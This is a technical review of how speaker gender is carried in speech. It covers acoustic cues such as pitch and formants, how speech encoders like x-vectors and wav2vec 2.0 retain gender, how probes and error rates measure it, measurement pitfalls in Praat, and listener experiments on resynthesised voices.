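# Speaker gender in speech representations: acoustic cues, what self-supervised models encode, and how to remove it

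## What a gender label, an acoustic cue and a speech representation are

A recording of speech carries information about the speaker as well as the words. Speech software usually first runs the audio through a speech encoder, a neural network that turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers). These vectors are the representation that later stages use. Few encoders learn from gender labels, yet many preserve the speaker's gender in a form that a very simple program can read. Anyone who stores recordings, or shares vectors computed from them, therefore has to consider whether someone else could use them to work out which speakers are men and which are women.

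Privacy is one reason to keep a speaker's gender out of a speech representation. A bank that checks callers by voice needs to know whether the caller is the account holder, not the caller's gender. In *Fairness and Privacy in Voice Biometrics*, Chouchane, Panariello and colleagues (2023) base their argument on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. They count gender as personal data, and under the principle of data minimisation, organisations should process no more personal data than their purpose requires. Hiding gender also limits what anyone can do with the representations if they leak.

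Unequal treatment is another reason to hide gender. Chouchane and colleagues cite evidence that gender affects how well voice authentication works and that voice assistants show gender bias in their responses. A system without access to gender has one less way to discriminate, but it may still work less well for women. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that traced lower speech recognition accuracy for women to training data with too few female speakers, a shortage that hiding gender doesn't correct.

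The main reason to keep gender in a speech representation is translation. A French translator who hears "I was born" must choose between *né* for a man and *née* for a woman, and the English words don't indicate which. Software that transcribes speech before translating it loses the information in the voice. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues found in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) that translations tend toward masculine forms when the representation contains little information about gender. But the voice is a poor guide to gender for some people, including transgender speakers, children and people with vocal impairments, as Gaido and colleagues point out. They preferred to give the system the speaker's gender as a separate input. That seems right, because a translator needs the form the speaker wants and should rely on the voice only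 when nobody has asked the speaker.

### Whose gender, and who recorded it

Sex is a classification by anatomy and biology, usually made at birth. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. Perceived gender is the gender that a listener or a classifier assigns to a voice. The three agree for many speakers, but not for all. For example, strangers on the telephone may take a transgender woman for a man. A gender label, the entry beside a speaker's name in a dataset, can stand for any of the three. Two widely used speech collections show that its meaning depends heavily on who entered it.

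MuST-C is a collection of TED talks with translations. Gaido and colleagues added gender labels to it by hand. They used each talk's identifier to find the speaker's name, then noted the pronouns in that person's description on the TED website. This gave 2,294 speakers, 1,569 described as "he" and 725 as "she". They chose this slow method over automatic detection from pitch because pitch separates women from children poorly, and because a label inferred from the voice would misclassify some transgender speakers. They left speakers described as "they" out of the training data because there were only a few and because the reference translations had no gender-neutral forms.

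Gaido and colleagues wrote that a pronoun on a profile page shows which linguistic forms a speaker accepts and does not map directly onto gender identity. Later descriptions are less precise. Fucci and colleagues call the same labels "self-declared pronouns" in their account of the data and "self-declared gender identities" in their ethics statement. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) attributes the labels in MuST-SHE, a test set built from the same kind of talks, to speakers' self-identification in public profiles. "Self-declared" is a fair short description of the pronouns, but it assumes that the speakers chose them. The profiles are in the third person, and the speakers may not have written every word.

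LibriSpeech holds about 1,000 hours of English read aloud for LibriVox, a volunteer audiobook project, according to OpenSLR, the site that distributes it. Its readers file gives a gender for each speaker. According to the notes to the metadata, this entry came from "quickly reviewing tiny fraction of the audio" to catch recordings with several speakers and other faults. The notes describe the process as fallible and gender as perhaps the only more or less reliable entry about the readers. The label therefore most likely reflects how a reader sounded to a reviewer, perhaps with help from the reader's name, which is in the same database.

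Results on the two datasets therefore mean different things. On LibriSpeech, a program that predicts the label from the voice is probably predicting another listener's judgement of that voice, so high accuracy is almost guaranteed. On MuST-C, a wrong prediction may mean either that the program missed a cue or that the speaker's voice does not sound the way most people expect from someone with that pronoun.

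Both collections use two gender categories, as does most research. Fucci and colleagues used two because they lacked large datasets with non-binary voices; Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, used two "for the sake of simplicity". A binary label doesn't describe speakers who fit neither category. It also doesn't capture differences of degree, although voices vary continuously and two women can sound very different. This matters for claims that a method removes gender, because the method might erase only the average difference between men and women, and a test with two labels would not detect the variation left within each group. A good average result also doesn't show how well the method works for the few people whose voice and label disagree, some of whom could be harmed more by exposure than anyone else in the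 data.

### How a voice comes to carry gender

An acoustic cue is a measurable property of sound that helps a listener or a program tell one thing from another. The two main cues to gender are fundamental frequency and formants, and the source-filter theory of speech explains where they come from. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate, producing a buzz that is the source. The fundamental frequency, or F0, is the rate at which the folds open and close, measured in hertz (cycles per second), and listeners hear it as pitch. The buzz then passes through the vocal tract (the throat and mouth), which acts as a filter because the air inside it resonates at certain frequencies and strengthens them. These resonances are the formants, numbered F1, F2, F3 and so on from the lowest up.

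Source and filter can change separately. Singing one vowel up a scale raises F0 while the formants stay roughly where they were, and moving from "ee" to "ah" on a held note shifts the formants without changing F0.

Puberty changes both. Cartei, Cowles and Reby (2012), in *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, give average vocal fold lengths of 16 mm in men and 10 mm in women, and longer folds vibrate more slowly, at about 120 Hz against 200 Hz. Men's vocal tracts are longer too, about 18 cm against 15 cm. The effect on the formants follows from treating the tract as a uniform tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips:

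$$F_i = \frac{(2i-1)\,c}{4L}$$

Here *i* is the number of the formant, *c* is the speed of sound (about 35,000 cm per second) and *L* is the length of the tube. An 18 cm tube has its first resonance near 486 Hz, and a 15 cm tube has its first near 583 Hz. The higher formants differ by the same ratio.

Real vowels depart from this because the tongue and lips narrow the tube in different places. The formants therefore depend on both the vowel, such as "ee" or "ah", and the length of the vocal tract. This makes gender harder to remove, since a transcription system needs the formants to recognise vowels.

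Anatomy only partly explains gender differences in the voice. Cartei and colleagues review studies in which boys spoke with lower formants than girls before puberty, when their vocal tracts barely differ. In their own experiment, 32 British adults read aloud in their normal voice and then as "masculine" and as "feminine" as they could. Both sexes generally lowered F0 and formants to sound masculine and raised them to sound feminine. On single vowels, the men's average F0 rose from 108 Hz to 152 Hz when they feminised their voices, and the women's fell from 202 Hz to 186 Hz when they masculinised theirs. So people can change these cues at will, though the group averages did not cross even when the men feminised their voices and the women masculinised theirs. The speakers were students with no training in the task, so the result doesn't show how far practice could shift these cues.

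### From sound to vectors

The x-vector network and wav2vec 2.0 are two models often used in research on gender in speech. The x-vector network is trained to identify speakers and produces one vector for a whole utterance, while wav2vec 2.0 is trained on unlabelled audio and produces a vector about every 20 milliseconds.

Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018), in *X-Vectors*, built their network to recognise speakers. It takes in audio as 25-millisecond frames, each described by 24 numbers that give the energy in 24 frequency bands. Five frame layers process these numbers. The first combines five neighbouring frames, and by the third layer each output depends on fifteen frames. The fourth and fifth layers process the third layer's output without adding more frames. The fifth layer produces a vector of 1,500 numbers for every frame, so a long recording still produces more vectors than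 a short one.

Pooling removes that difference by combining the frame vectors of an utterance into one vector, usually by averaging. The x-vector network computes the mean and standard deviation of each of the 1,500 numbers over time and joins them into a vector of 3,000 numbers. If an utterance has two frames, and one position holds 2 in the first and 6 in the second, pooling gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for that position. Pooling discards the order of the frames.

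The next layer compresses the 3,000 numbers to 512. Its output is the x-vector, a type of speaker embedding, which is a single vector per utterance meant to identify the speaker. During training, further layers use the x-vector to predict which of the training speakers was talking, and each wrong prediction leads to small corrections throughout the network. Those last layers are not needed after training. The rest of the network can produce an x-vector for someone who was not in the training data, and a separate classifier compares two x-vectors to decide whether they come from the same person.

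Wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is self-supervised because it learns by predicting hidden stretches of unlabelled audio. This first round of learning is called pretraining.

1. A convolutional front end, seven layers of small filters that slide along the raw waveform, produces one vector about every 20 milliseconds. Ten seconds of speech give roughly 490 vectors.
2. A quantiser assigns each of these vectors a code. It picks one entry from each of two lists of 320, which allows at most 102,400 different codes.
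3. The training program hides about 49% of the time steps, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, by overwriting their vectors with a shared filler vector.
4. A transformer, a network in which every time step can draw on every other, reads the damaged sequence and outputs a new vector for each step.
5. At each hidden step the model must pick the true code from 101 candidates. The 100 wrong ones, the distractors, come from other hidden steps of the same utterance.

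The quantity that training reduces at a hidden step *t* is

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

where *c_t* is the transformer's output, *q_t* is the true code's vector, "sim" is the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way), κ is a constant set to 0.1, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. The loss falls as the output moves towards the true code and away from the distractors. A second term encourages the model to use all the entries in its lists.

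Two later models kept most of the design but changed the task. HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) drops the distractors and predicts which cluster a separate algorithm has assigned each hidden frame to. Later rounds form better clusters from the model's own vectors. WavLM (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also predicts clusters, but some of its recordings have noise or a second voice mixed in, so the model must follow the main speaker.

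### Why gender survives, and how to measure it

The x-vector network is trained on speaker identities and wav2vec 2.0 on unlabeled audio, so neither is trained to recognize gender. Gender information would still remain in x-vectors because it helps the network identify speakers. The cues in a person's voice are fairly stable from one recording to the next, and knowing that the speaker is a woman rules out a large share of the candidates.

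This reasoning does not apply to wav2vec 2.0, because all the distractors come from the same utterance, and so normally from the same voice. Knowing the speaker's gender therefore rules none of them out. The codes also seem to drop some detail about the speaker. When Baevski and colleagues used the original continuous vectors as targets instead of the codes, the model picked the right candidate 78% of the time in training, up from 62%, but was slightly worse at transcription. They attribute this to traces of the speaker and background in the continuous targets, which make the training task easier and the learning less general.

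But the codes are only the targets. The transformer's input is still the continuous vectors, which can hold pitch and formants in full detail, and the loss doesn't penalise the model for passing these cues on. The cues may even help the model fill a gap from its surroundings. A given vowel has different formants in a long vocal tract and a short one, so the model could predict better by encoding the type of voice. This mechanism is plausible, but Baevski and colleagues did not test it. Such cues are more directly useful to WavLM, which has to distinguish two overlapping voices, and Chen and colleagues list preserving speaker identity among their aims.

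Researchers usually check whether an encoder's vectors carry an attribute by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the vectors while the encoder stays frozen. If a probe identifies the gender of 90 out of 100 new speakers, half of them women, the vectors carry gender, because guessing would get only about 50 right. In an unbalanced group, always guessing the majority gender gets more than half right. *Probing the Information Encoded in X-Vectors* (Raj, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) used 49 men and 13 women, so a probe that always answered "male" would have been right for about 79% of the speakers. The paper's probe reached close to 99% on x-vectors from a network whose training recordings included added noise and echo. However, the paper describes splitting the recordings, not the speakers, into training and test sets, so the probe may have partly recognised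 individuals.

More recently, Herron and colleagues probed the self-supervised models wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM before any fine-tuning (further training for one task, such as transcription). They designed the probes to generalize to speakers outside their training data. Gender was the only trait the probes predicted almost perfectly; age, dialect and ethnicity were all harder. Before probing, they averaged the frame vectors, reasoning that speech sounds vary and largely cancel out, while a speaker's traits persist through the utterance. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not whether the model uses it to translate or transcribe.

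This work uses the equal error rate (EER) for both speaker identity and gender. The measure comes from speaker verification, where a system can wrongly accept an impostor or wrongly reject the right person. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. If a system at that threshold accepts 4 in 100 impostors and rejects 4 in 100 genuine speakers, its EER is 4%. The best x-vector system of Snyder and colleagues had an EER of 4.16% on speech from online videos. For gender, the two mistakes are classifying women as men and men as women, and an EER of 50% is chance. A voice login that hides the speaker's gender should therefore have a low EER for identity and one near 50% for gender. An EER far above 50% would not hide gender better, because an attacker who noticed could reverse every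 answer.

The word error rate (WER) is the number of words that a transcript substitutes, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct text. "The cat sat on a hat" for "the cat sat on the mat" has two substitutions in six words, a WER of 33%. Baevski and colleagues' best model reached 1.8% on LibriSpeech's cleaner test recordings and 3.3% on the harder ones. Researchers who alter speech to hide gender report WER to show how much the alteration harms transcription. Replacing the speech with silence would also bring the EER for gender to 50%, but the WER would be 100%.

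## Measuring pitch, formants and other cues in a recording

Praat, a free program for analysing speech sounds, can measure the main cues to gender in a recording. These measurements are worth making before training a probe, because pitch alone separates most men from most women. A probe that labels 96% of speakers correctly may therefore be using only the pitch information in the vectors. The measurements also identify speakers whose voices are unusual for their label, for whom a method that removes gender on average may fail.

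The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Select the voiced speech. Vowels and sounds such as "m" have an F0 because the vocal folds vibrate, while silence and sounds such as "s" have none. Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans*, measured 12,901 Icelanders and used speech recognition software to cut out pauses and reject recordings that did not match the script.
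2. Track F0. Praat compares a short window of sound with a delayed copy of itself and looks for the delay at which the two match best. That delay is one cycle of the vocal folds, so 5 milliseconds means an F0 of 200 Hz. Repeating this along the recording gives a curve.
3. Take the median of the curve. If the tracker reports 200 Hz in nine frames and 100 Hz by mistake in a tenth, the mean falls to 190 Hz but the median stays at 200 Hz.
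4. Estimate the formants of each vowel. The standard method, linear prediction, finds the filter that best predicts each point in the sound wave from the points just before it, and the peaks of that filter are the estimated formants. Chládková, Boersma and Podlipský, in *On-line Formant Shifting as a Function of F0*, measured the middle 40% of each vowel, away from the neighbouring consonants, and took the median over seven words.
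5. Work out the formant spacing, and from it the apparent length of the vocal tract.

The last step relies on the uniform tube, in which neighbouring formants are always the same distance apart. Cartei and colleagues estimated that distance, Δ*F*, by fitting a straight line to the first four formants:

$$\Delta F = \frac{\sum_i x_i F_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad x_i = \frac{2i-1}{2}, \qquad L = \frac{c}{2\,\Delta F}$$

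The men in their experiment had average formants of 473, 1,620, 2,609 and 3,509 Hz in their normal voices. Multiplying these by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, adding the results and dividing by 21 gives a spacing of 1,022 Hz, which corresponds to a vocal-tract length of 17.1 cm. The women's spacing was 1,182 Hz, which gives 14.8 cm. These lengths are called "apparent" because they describe the uniform tube that best fits the formants, rather than the speaker's actual vocal tract.

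Lammert and Narayanan (2015), in *On Short-Time Estimation of Vocal Tract Length from Formant Frequencies*, checked estimates of this kind against magnetic resonance images of five speakers. A simpler formula, which divides the distance from F1 to F4 by three, had a typical error of 4.1 cm on single frames, more than the average difference in vocal tract length between men and women. Weights fitted to the data cut the error to 1.3 cm, mostly by relying on F4, which varies less than the lower formants from one speech sound to the next. The line fit above weights the formants in similar proportions, so its error is probably closer to 1.3 cm. But Lammert and Narayanan tested their weights on other frames from the same five speakers, so the error for a new speaker may well be larger.

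Researchers often choose the measurement settings by the speaker's gender label. Gisladottir and colleagues had Praat search for an F0 between 60 and 220 Hz in men and between 100 and 300 Hz in women, and for formants below 5,000 Hz in men and 5,500 Hz in women. Such limits prevent errors on typical voices, but they also make it impossible to record a man's F0 as 230 Hz or a woman's as 90 Hz, so unusual speakers appear more typical than they are. The settings also leak information about the label into the data used to train a classifier. For an audit of gender information, one wide range for all speakers is safer. He, Tang and Xian (2026), in *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*, searched for F0 from 75 to 500 Hz in all speakers, although they too set the formant ceiling by sex.

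### Pitch in adults

F0 changes with age, which the round figures of 120 Hz for men and 200 Hz for women don't show. In the Icelandic sample, men's F0 stayed at about 124 Hz until around 60 and then rose, reaching 137 Hz by 90. Women's F0 fell from 223 Hz in their twenties to 197 Hz at 60.

People hear pitch differences as ratios, so the semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, is a better unit than the hertz for comparing voices:

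$$\text{semitones} = 12 \log_2 \frac{F0_a}{F0_b}$$

The gap between 200 and 120 Hz is 8.8 semitones, about three quarters of an octave. Among the Icelanders, the gap between women and men narrowed from 10.2 semitones in early adulthood to 8.0 at age 60. A classifier that relies on pitch should therefore make more mistakes with older speakers.

He et al. recorded 40 men and 40 women aged about 20, whose sex was self-reported. Average F0 differed by 97.5 Hz between the sexes, about four times the standard deviation within one sex (Cohen's *d* = 4.02). If F0 were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a cut-off halfway between their means would misclassify about 2% of speakers. *Contribution of voice fundamental frequency and formants* (Poon, 2011) reports that earlier studies of English vowels classified speaker sex with about 96% accuracy from F0 and 92% from formants. In Poon's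 own recordings of ten men and ten women, the sexes did not overlap in F0, but they overlapped considerably in the first two formants and slightly in the third.

The true overlap in F0 is probably larger than these studies suggest, because researchers tend to leave out the speakers who produce it. Calls to a customer service line are not screened this way. In *The Interaction of Gender, Occupation, and Fine Phonetic Detail*, Weirich (2025) dropped three women over 57 from the pitch analysis because they smoked heavily. Their F0 values were 130, 150 and 170 Hz. He and colleagues dropped two of their 82 recruits because Praat could not track their F0 reliably.

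### Formants in adults, and what the tube gets wrong

The uniform-tube formula predicts a second formant of 3 × 35,000 / (4 × 18), or 1,458 Hz, for an 18 cm vocal tract. The table compares the predictions with the averages that Cartei and colleagues measured over nine English vowels, spoken normally by 17 men and 14 women.

| | F1 (Hz) | F2 (Hz) | F3 (Hz) | F4 (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube of 18 cm | 486 | 1,458 | 2,431 | 3,403 |
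| Men, measured | 473 | 1,620 | 2,609 | 3,509 |
| Tube of 15 cm | 583 | 1,750 | 2,917 | 4,083 |
| Women, measured | 648 | 1,925 | 2,917 | 4,090 |

The fit is good for such a crude model, and the women's two upper formants are within 10 Hz of the predicted values. The lower formants fit less well. The tube model also predicts that all of the women's formants are 20% higher than the men's, but the measured differences range from 12% for F3 to 37% for F1. Scaling an average man's formants by a single factor would therefore not produce those of an average woman.

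The formants of single vowels differ much more from the tube's resonances. Smith (2014), in *Does knowing speaker sex facilitate vowel recognition at short durations?*, gives the first three formants of "ee" as about 270, 2,300 and 3,000 Hz for men and 300, 2,800 and 3,300 Hz for women. For this vowel, the tongue narrows the tube towards the front of the mouth, which lowers F1 and raises F2. Narrowing a tube where the air moves most in a given resonance lowers the frequency of that resonance, while narrowing it where the pressure varies most raises it.

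Formants depend more on which vowel someone is saying than on the length of their vocal tract. Lammert and Narayanan cite an estimate that length accounts for at most 18% of formant variation. A woman's "ee" has a far lower F1 than a man's "ah", so comparing speakers' formants only makes sense within the same vowel.

Even then, some vowels separate the sexes much better than others. He and colleagues divided the distance from F1 to F4 by three and found that the result differed between women and men by 196 Hz for "ee" (*d* = 2.07), 154 Hz for "oo" (*d* = 1.83) and only 66 Hz for "ah" (*d* = 0.75). If the values again follow bell curves, a cut-off on "ee" would misclassify about 15% of speakers and one on "ah" about 35%. The uncertainty range for "ah" included no difference. Part of this may be measurement error, since this formula was the least accurate when checked against the scans.

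### Why the sexes diverge at puberty

Testosterone enlarges the larynx in boys and makes the vocal folds longer and heavier. The larynx also descends for a second time, which lengthens the throat above it. *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation* reports that this leaves the larynx a full vertebra lower in men than in women. Men's greater height also makes their vocal tracts longer. Smith reports that formants fall by about 30% in males and 20% in females between the age of four and adulthood.

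The commonly cited lengths of the vocal folds and vocal tract are uncertain, since some studies have measured different values. *Laryngeal Dimensions* used scans and found that vocal folds averaged 18.4 mm in 48 males and 15.3 mm in 52 females, with plenty of overlap, while the usual figures are 16 and 10 mm. *Anatomic development of the upper airway during the first five years* reported average vocal tract lengths of 16.1 cm in men and 14.1 cm in women, compared with the usual 18 and 15 cm. Some of the disagreement may come from where each study placed the ends of the folds or the tract.

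If men's folds are only 20% longer, length alone cannot explain an F0 gap of 8.8 semitones, so thickness, tension and shape must contribute. *Post-pubertal developmental trajectories of laryngeal shape and size in humans* supports this, reporting that the shape of the cartilage around the folds affects F0 and, within each sex, does not depend on larynx size. F0 is also not a good measure of body size, because He and colleagues found little sign that taller people had lower voices than shorter people of the same sex.

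### Breathiness, "s" sounds and other secondary cues

How a voice varies and how the speaker pronounces words are also cues to gender. Researchers usually express pitch variability as the standard deviation of F0 divided by its mean, because the same melody spans more hertz in a higher voice. Men vary their pitch less than women on average. Test statistics from Cartei and colleagues allow this cue to be compared with the main ones, F0 and formant spacing. When their participants read a passage aloud, sex accounted for about 86% of the variation between speakers in F0, 73% in formant spacing and 14% in pitch variability, averaged over their normal, masculine and feminine voices. Pitch variability did not differ between the sexes on single vowels, which have little melody to vary.

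Breathiness depends on how completely the vocal folds close. In a breathy voice, air leaks through, and energy drops steeply from the lowest harmonic (the components of the buzz at whole multiples of F0 are its harmonics) to the higher ones. A common measure of this slope, called spectral tilt, subtracts the level of the second harmonic from that of the first, after correcting for the formants. Women's voices are breathier on average, though tilt also varies with health and speaking style.

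Weirich reviews several further differences. The hiss of "s" peaks at a lower frequency in men. Women have a larger vowel space, meaning their vowels lie further apart when plotted by F1 and F2, which usually makes their speech clearer. Men tend to speak faster. None of these cues is likely to identify a speaker's gender reliably on its own, but they matter for removing gender from a recording, because shifting the pitch doesn't change the speaking rate or the relative spacing of the vowels.

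Chládková and colleagues tested one explanation for women's larger vowel space. A high voice has widely spaced harmonics, which outline the formants poorly, so women may spread their vowels further apart to stay intelligible. Nine Czech women and nine Czech men read phrases at a low, normal and high pitch. The women's F1 rose by 12.5% from the low to the high condition, while the men's hardly changed. That fits the explanation, since a man who raises his pitch still has fairly dense harmonics, but some kinds of measurement error would produce the same result.

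### Anatomy and habit

In Cartei and colleagues' recordings of single vowels, men who tried to sound feminine raised their F0 by 6 semitones, a little over half the distance to the women's normal average, while women who tried to sound masculine lowered theirs by only 1.5 semitones. The men also increased their formant spacing from 1,022 to 1,080 Hz, about a third of the gap between the sexes, which reduced their apparent vocal tract length from 17.1 to 16.2 cm. The women covered a similar share of the gap, increasing their apparent length from 14.8 to 15.5 cm. Speakers can change the length of the tract by raising or lowering the larynx and by spreading or rounding the lips.

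Both men and women found it easier to raise their pitch than to lower it. They also found it harder to keep their pitch changed in longer texts. When they read a passage in a masculine voice, men lowered their F0 by only 0.6% and women by 2.3%.

Some of this control is part of ordinary speech. Weirich recorded 36 German soldiers, kindergarten teachers and managers, who stated their own gender. Men who rated themselves as more feminine had a higher F0 and more widely spaced vowels. Average F0 did not differ between the occupations. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of the variation among men reflects how they see themselves.

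Children provide the best evidence that habit matters, because their anatomy can explain so little. Wong and Munson's *How do children mark gender phonetically?* reviews studies in which adults could tell boys from girls by their speech at two and a half. "S" sounds differ at three, in the same direction as in adults, formants begin to differ at around four, and F0 doesn't differ until about eight. Wong and Munson also measured voice quality in 55 children assigned female at birth and 55 assigned male. At three, the groups differed on one of four composite measures, with slightly laxer voices among the girls. At five they differed on none, so breathiness seems to contribute little at this age.

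Small anatomical differences between young boys and girls could instead explain the difference in formants. *Adults’ Perception of Children’s Vowel Production*, which also found a difference in formants but not in F0 among children under seven, suggests that throat size may be responsible. However, the scans in *Anatomic development of the upper airway during the first five years* showed no significant sex difference at age five. The difference closest to significance was a slightly longer middle throat in girls, which should lower their formants rather than raise them. Learned articulation is therefore the more likely cause, at least before school age.

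### How the measurements go wrong

A wave that repeats every 5 milliseconds also repeats every 10, so a tracker can mistake two cycles for one and report 100 Hz for a woman whose F0 is 200 Hz. The opposite mistake turns a man's 120 Hz into 240 Hz. These octave errors appear in the pitch curve as sudden jumps of 12 semitones, and in a histogram as a second, smaller peak at half or twice the main one. A few errors don't affect the median. If they occur in more than half of the frames, the median moves to the wrong octave and falls in the range typical of the other sex.

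Creaky voice can look like an octave error. The vocal folds vibrate slowly and irregularly, often at the end of a phrase, and the tracker returns scattered low values or none at all. But creak is a real part of the speech, and Wong and Munson note that many young Americans use it as a social signal. Chládková and colleagues excluded the few creaky vowels in their recordings, along with noisy and unnatural ones. Excluding creak is reasonable when measuring typical pitch, but in an audit it would discard a habit that may help to identify a group.

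Formants become harder to measure as pitch rises. A voice has energy only at its harmonics, so a speaker at 120 Hz has eight harmonics below 1,000 Hz from which to infer a formant, while a speaker at 250 Hz has three. Linear prediction tends to pull the estimate towards the nearest harmonic. Chen, Whalen and Shadle examined this bias with 470,000 synthetic vowels in *F0-induced formant measurement errors result in biased variabilities*. In a voice at 250 Hz, a true F1 of 583 Hz would drift towards 500 Hz. In the data, F1 values cluster at whole multiples of F0 and shift with pitch. This bias could explain some of the rise in F1 among the Czech women. The problem affects women and children most, and Dempster (1996), in *A Large-Scale Analysis Of The Acoustic-Phonetic Markers Of Speaker Sex*, called formant estimators "notoriously unreliable when faced with female speech".

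Telephones distort formants too. A traditional line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, which removes the fundamental, but a tracker can still recover F0 from the spacing of the harmonics above it. Mobile networks also change F0 little and formants more, especially when software tracks the formants automatically, according to *Impact of the GSM mobile phone network on the speech signal*.

Byrne and Foulkes (2004), in *The 'Mobile Phone Effect' on vowel formants*, found that F1 was 29% higher over a mobile phone than in a direct recording, while F2 barely changed. An error of that size would raise the average man's F1 in the table from 473 to 610 Hz, most of the way to the average woman's. The line fit for formant spacing gives F1 little weight, but it depends heavily on F4 (3,509 Hz for men and 4,090 Hz for women), which lies outside the traditional telephone band. Most of the energy of "s"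 is also outside that band.

As a group, telephone recordings therefore stand out for their high F1 and missing or implausibly low F4 values. No single correction will fix these measurements. Kinoshita and Osanai (2022), in *Effects of mobile phone transmission on formant measurements*, recorded 306 Japanese men through a microphone and a mobile network at the same time, and the changes to all four formants varied unpredictably from man to man. When a dataset mixes telephone and studio recordings, it is safer to compare men and women within each type. Otherwise, if more of the men were recorded by phone, a difference between recording types could be mistaken for a difference between the sexes.

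## Testing which cues listeners use to judge gender

Measurements show how men's and women's voices differ, but not which differences listeners use to judge a speaker's gender. Altering a recording to hide gender from listeners requires changing the cues they use. These cues also influence the gender labels that people assign by ear, as they probably did for LibriSpeech.

Listeners rarely misjudge the sex of an ordinary adult speaker. In *Comparing accuracy in voice-based assessments of biological speaker traits across speech types*, they were correct 95% of the time from a single vowel and 99% from a paragraph. This accuracy is weak evidence of which cues they use, because low pitch and low formants usually occur in the same people. A listener using only pitch and a listener using only formants would give the same answer for most speakers.

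### Separating pitch from formants

To test one cue at a time, experimenters use resynthesis, in which software takes a recording apart, changes one property and rebuilds the sound. Many use STRAIGHT, a program that estimates the F0 curve and the spectral envelope separately. The envelope is a smooth outline of the energy at each frequency, and its peaks are the formants. Multiplying the F0 curve by a constant changes the pitch without moving the formants. Stretching the envelope along the frequency axis raises every formant by the same ratio, as a shorter vocal tract would.

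With these tools an experimenter can make the cues conflict, for example by giving a voice a typical man's pitch and a typical woman's formants. Another method, morphing, blends a male and a female recording in small steps. The experimenter can morph one cue, such as pitch, and hold everything else halfway between the two speakers.

Women's formants are not a uniformly scaled copy of men's, so a stretched male voice keeps a male pattern of formants even when their average is typical of a woman. Morphing avoids this because it can move each formant by a different amount.

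### Judging a voice without its own pitch

In *The Perception of Maleness and Femaleness in the Voice* (1971), Coleman removed pitch differences by having ten men and ten women speak with an artificial larynx, a device that supplies a buzz in place of the vocal folds. The buzz stayed at about 85 Hz for everyone, so the speakers differed only in how their vocal tracts shaped it. Fifteen students judged the sex of each speaker, and 88% of their answers were right.

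The students did much better on men (98%) than on women (79%), and most of them took two of the women for men. This is to be expected, because the buzz was low even for a man, so it matched the men's formants and conflicted with the women's. Most of the women still sounded female, which is good evidence that listeners can judge sex from the vocal tract alone. It doesn't show how much weight listeners normally give the vocal tract, because the students heard the whole tape once before answering and had time to notice that the pitch never changed and to disregard it.

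Coleman also measured the formants of "ee" and "oo" for each speaker. Speakers with lower average formants tended to sound more male, but the students separated the sexes better than these averages did. The students had heard a passage with about 175 speech sounds, and Coleman suggested that nearly all of these sounds, including hisses and bursts, contain some information about the size of the vocal tract.

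### Pitch against formants

Smith and Patterson (2005), in *The interaction of glottal-pulse rate and vocal-tract length*, recorded five vowels from one man and resynthesised them with many combinations of F0 (glottal-pulse rate) and tract length. F0 ranged from 61 to 523 Hz and tract length from 6.5 to 26.8 cm, well beyond the human range. Eight listeners classified each vowel as coming from a man, a woman, a boy or a girl. Within the normal range, F0 and tract length influenced the answers about equally. Smith and Patterson concluded that for vowels with a low F0 and a short tract, tract length decided the answer, which was usually "boy".

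The finding that pitch and vocal tract length matter about equally depends on how far each cue was varied. In the narrower of the two sets of vowels, each cue took seven evenly spaced values on a logarithmic scale. The average man and woman differ by about two steps in pitch and one in tract length. If one step has the same effect for both cues, pitch does more than tract length to distinguish typical men from typical women.

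Another possible explanation for the "boy" answers is that the low pitch made the speaker sound male and the short tract made him sound young. Vowels with a high pitch and a long tract also mostly sounded like a man or a boy. Overall, listeners answered "man" or "boy" 72% of the time and "woman" 11%. Smith and Patterson expected that vowels made from a woman's recordings would get more "woman" answers, because all the vowels they used kept one man's formant ratios. Their vowels also covered many combinations of pitch and tract length that no woman has.

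In *The identification of gender from synthetic speech*, Whiteside and Goodall started with a woman's vowels and lowered the F0, the formants or both, using a man's values as a guide. F0 mostly determined whether listeners heard a man or a woman, but formants mattered in some vowels, particularly those with a high F2 and F3.

The results of two morphing studies seem to conflict more sharply. *Perception of Voice Gender* (Skuk and Schweinberger, 2014) used syllables from two male–female pairs of speakers, with 16 listeners in each of its two experiments. When one property was morphed at a time and the rest were kept androgynous, F0 had the strongest effect on perceived gender, followed by the formants and then the spectrum level, which describes how energy is distributed across frequencies. Noisiness had no systematic effect. Morphing F0 and the formants together changed perceived gender as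 much as morphing everything.

By contrast, Pernet and Belin (2012), in *The role of pitch and timbre in voice gender categorization*, concluded that listeners rely mainly on timbre, meaning everything about a sound's quality except pitch and loudness. Their 33 listeners judged an average male voice and an average female voice saying "had", and nine blends of the two. When F0 stayed at 165 Hz and only timbre varied, answers changed from "male" to "female" along the series much as they did with the unaltered voices. When timbre stayed halfway and F0 rose from 110 to 220 Hz, answers changed more gradually. Pernet and Belin inferred that people use pitch only when timbre is ambiguous.

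Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as one cue. Timbre includes the formants and the spectrum level, which Skuk and Schweinberger tested separately. They also found that changing both together effectively changed the perceived gender, and they judged vocal tract resonances about as important as F0. Pitch can therefore be the strongest single property and still be weaker than the others combined.

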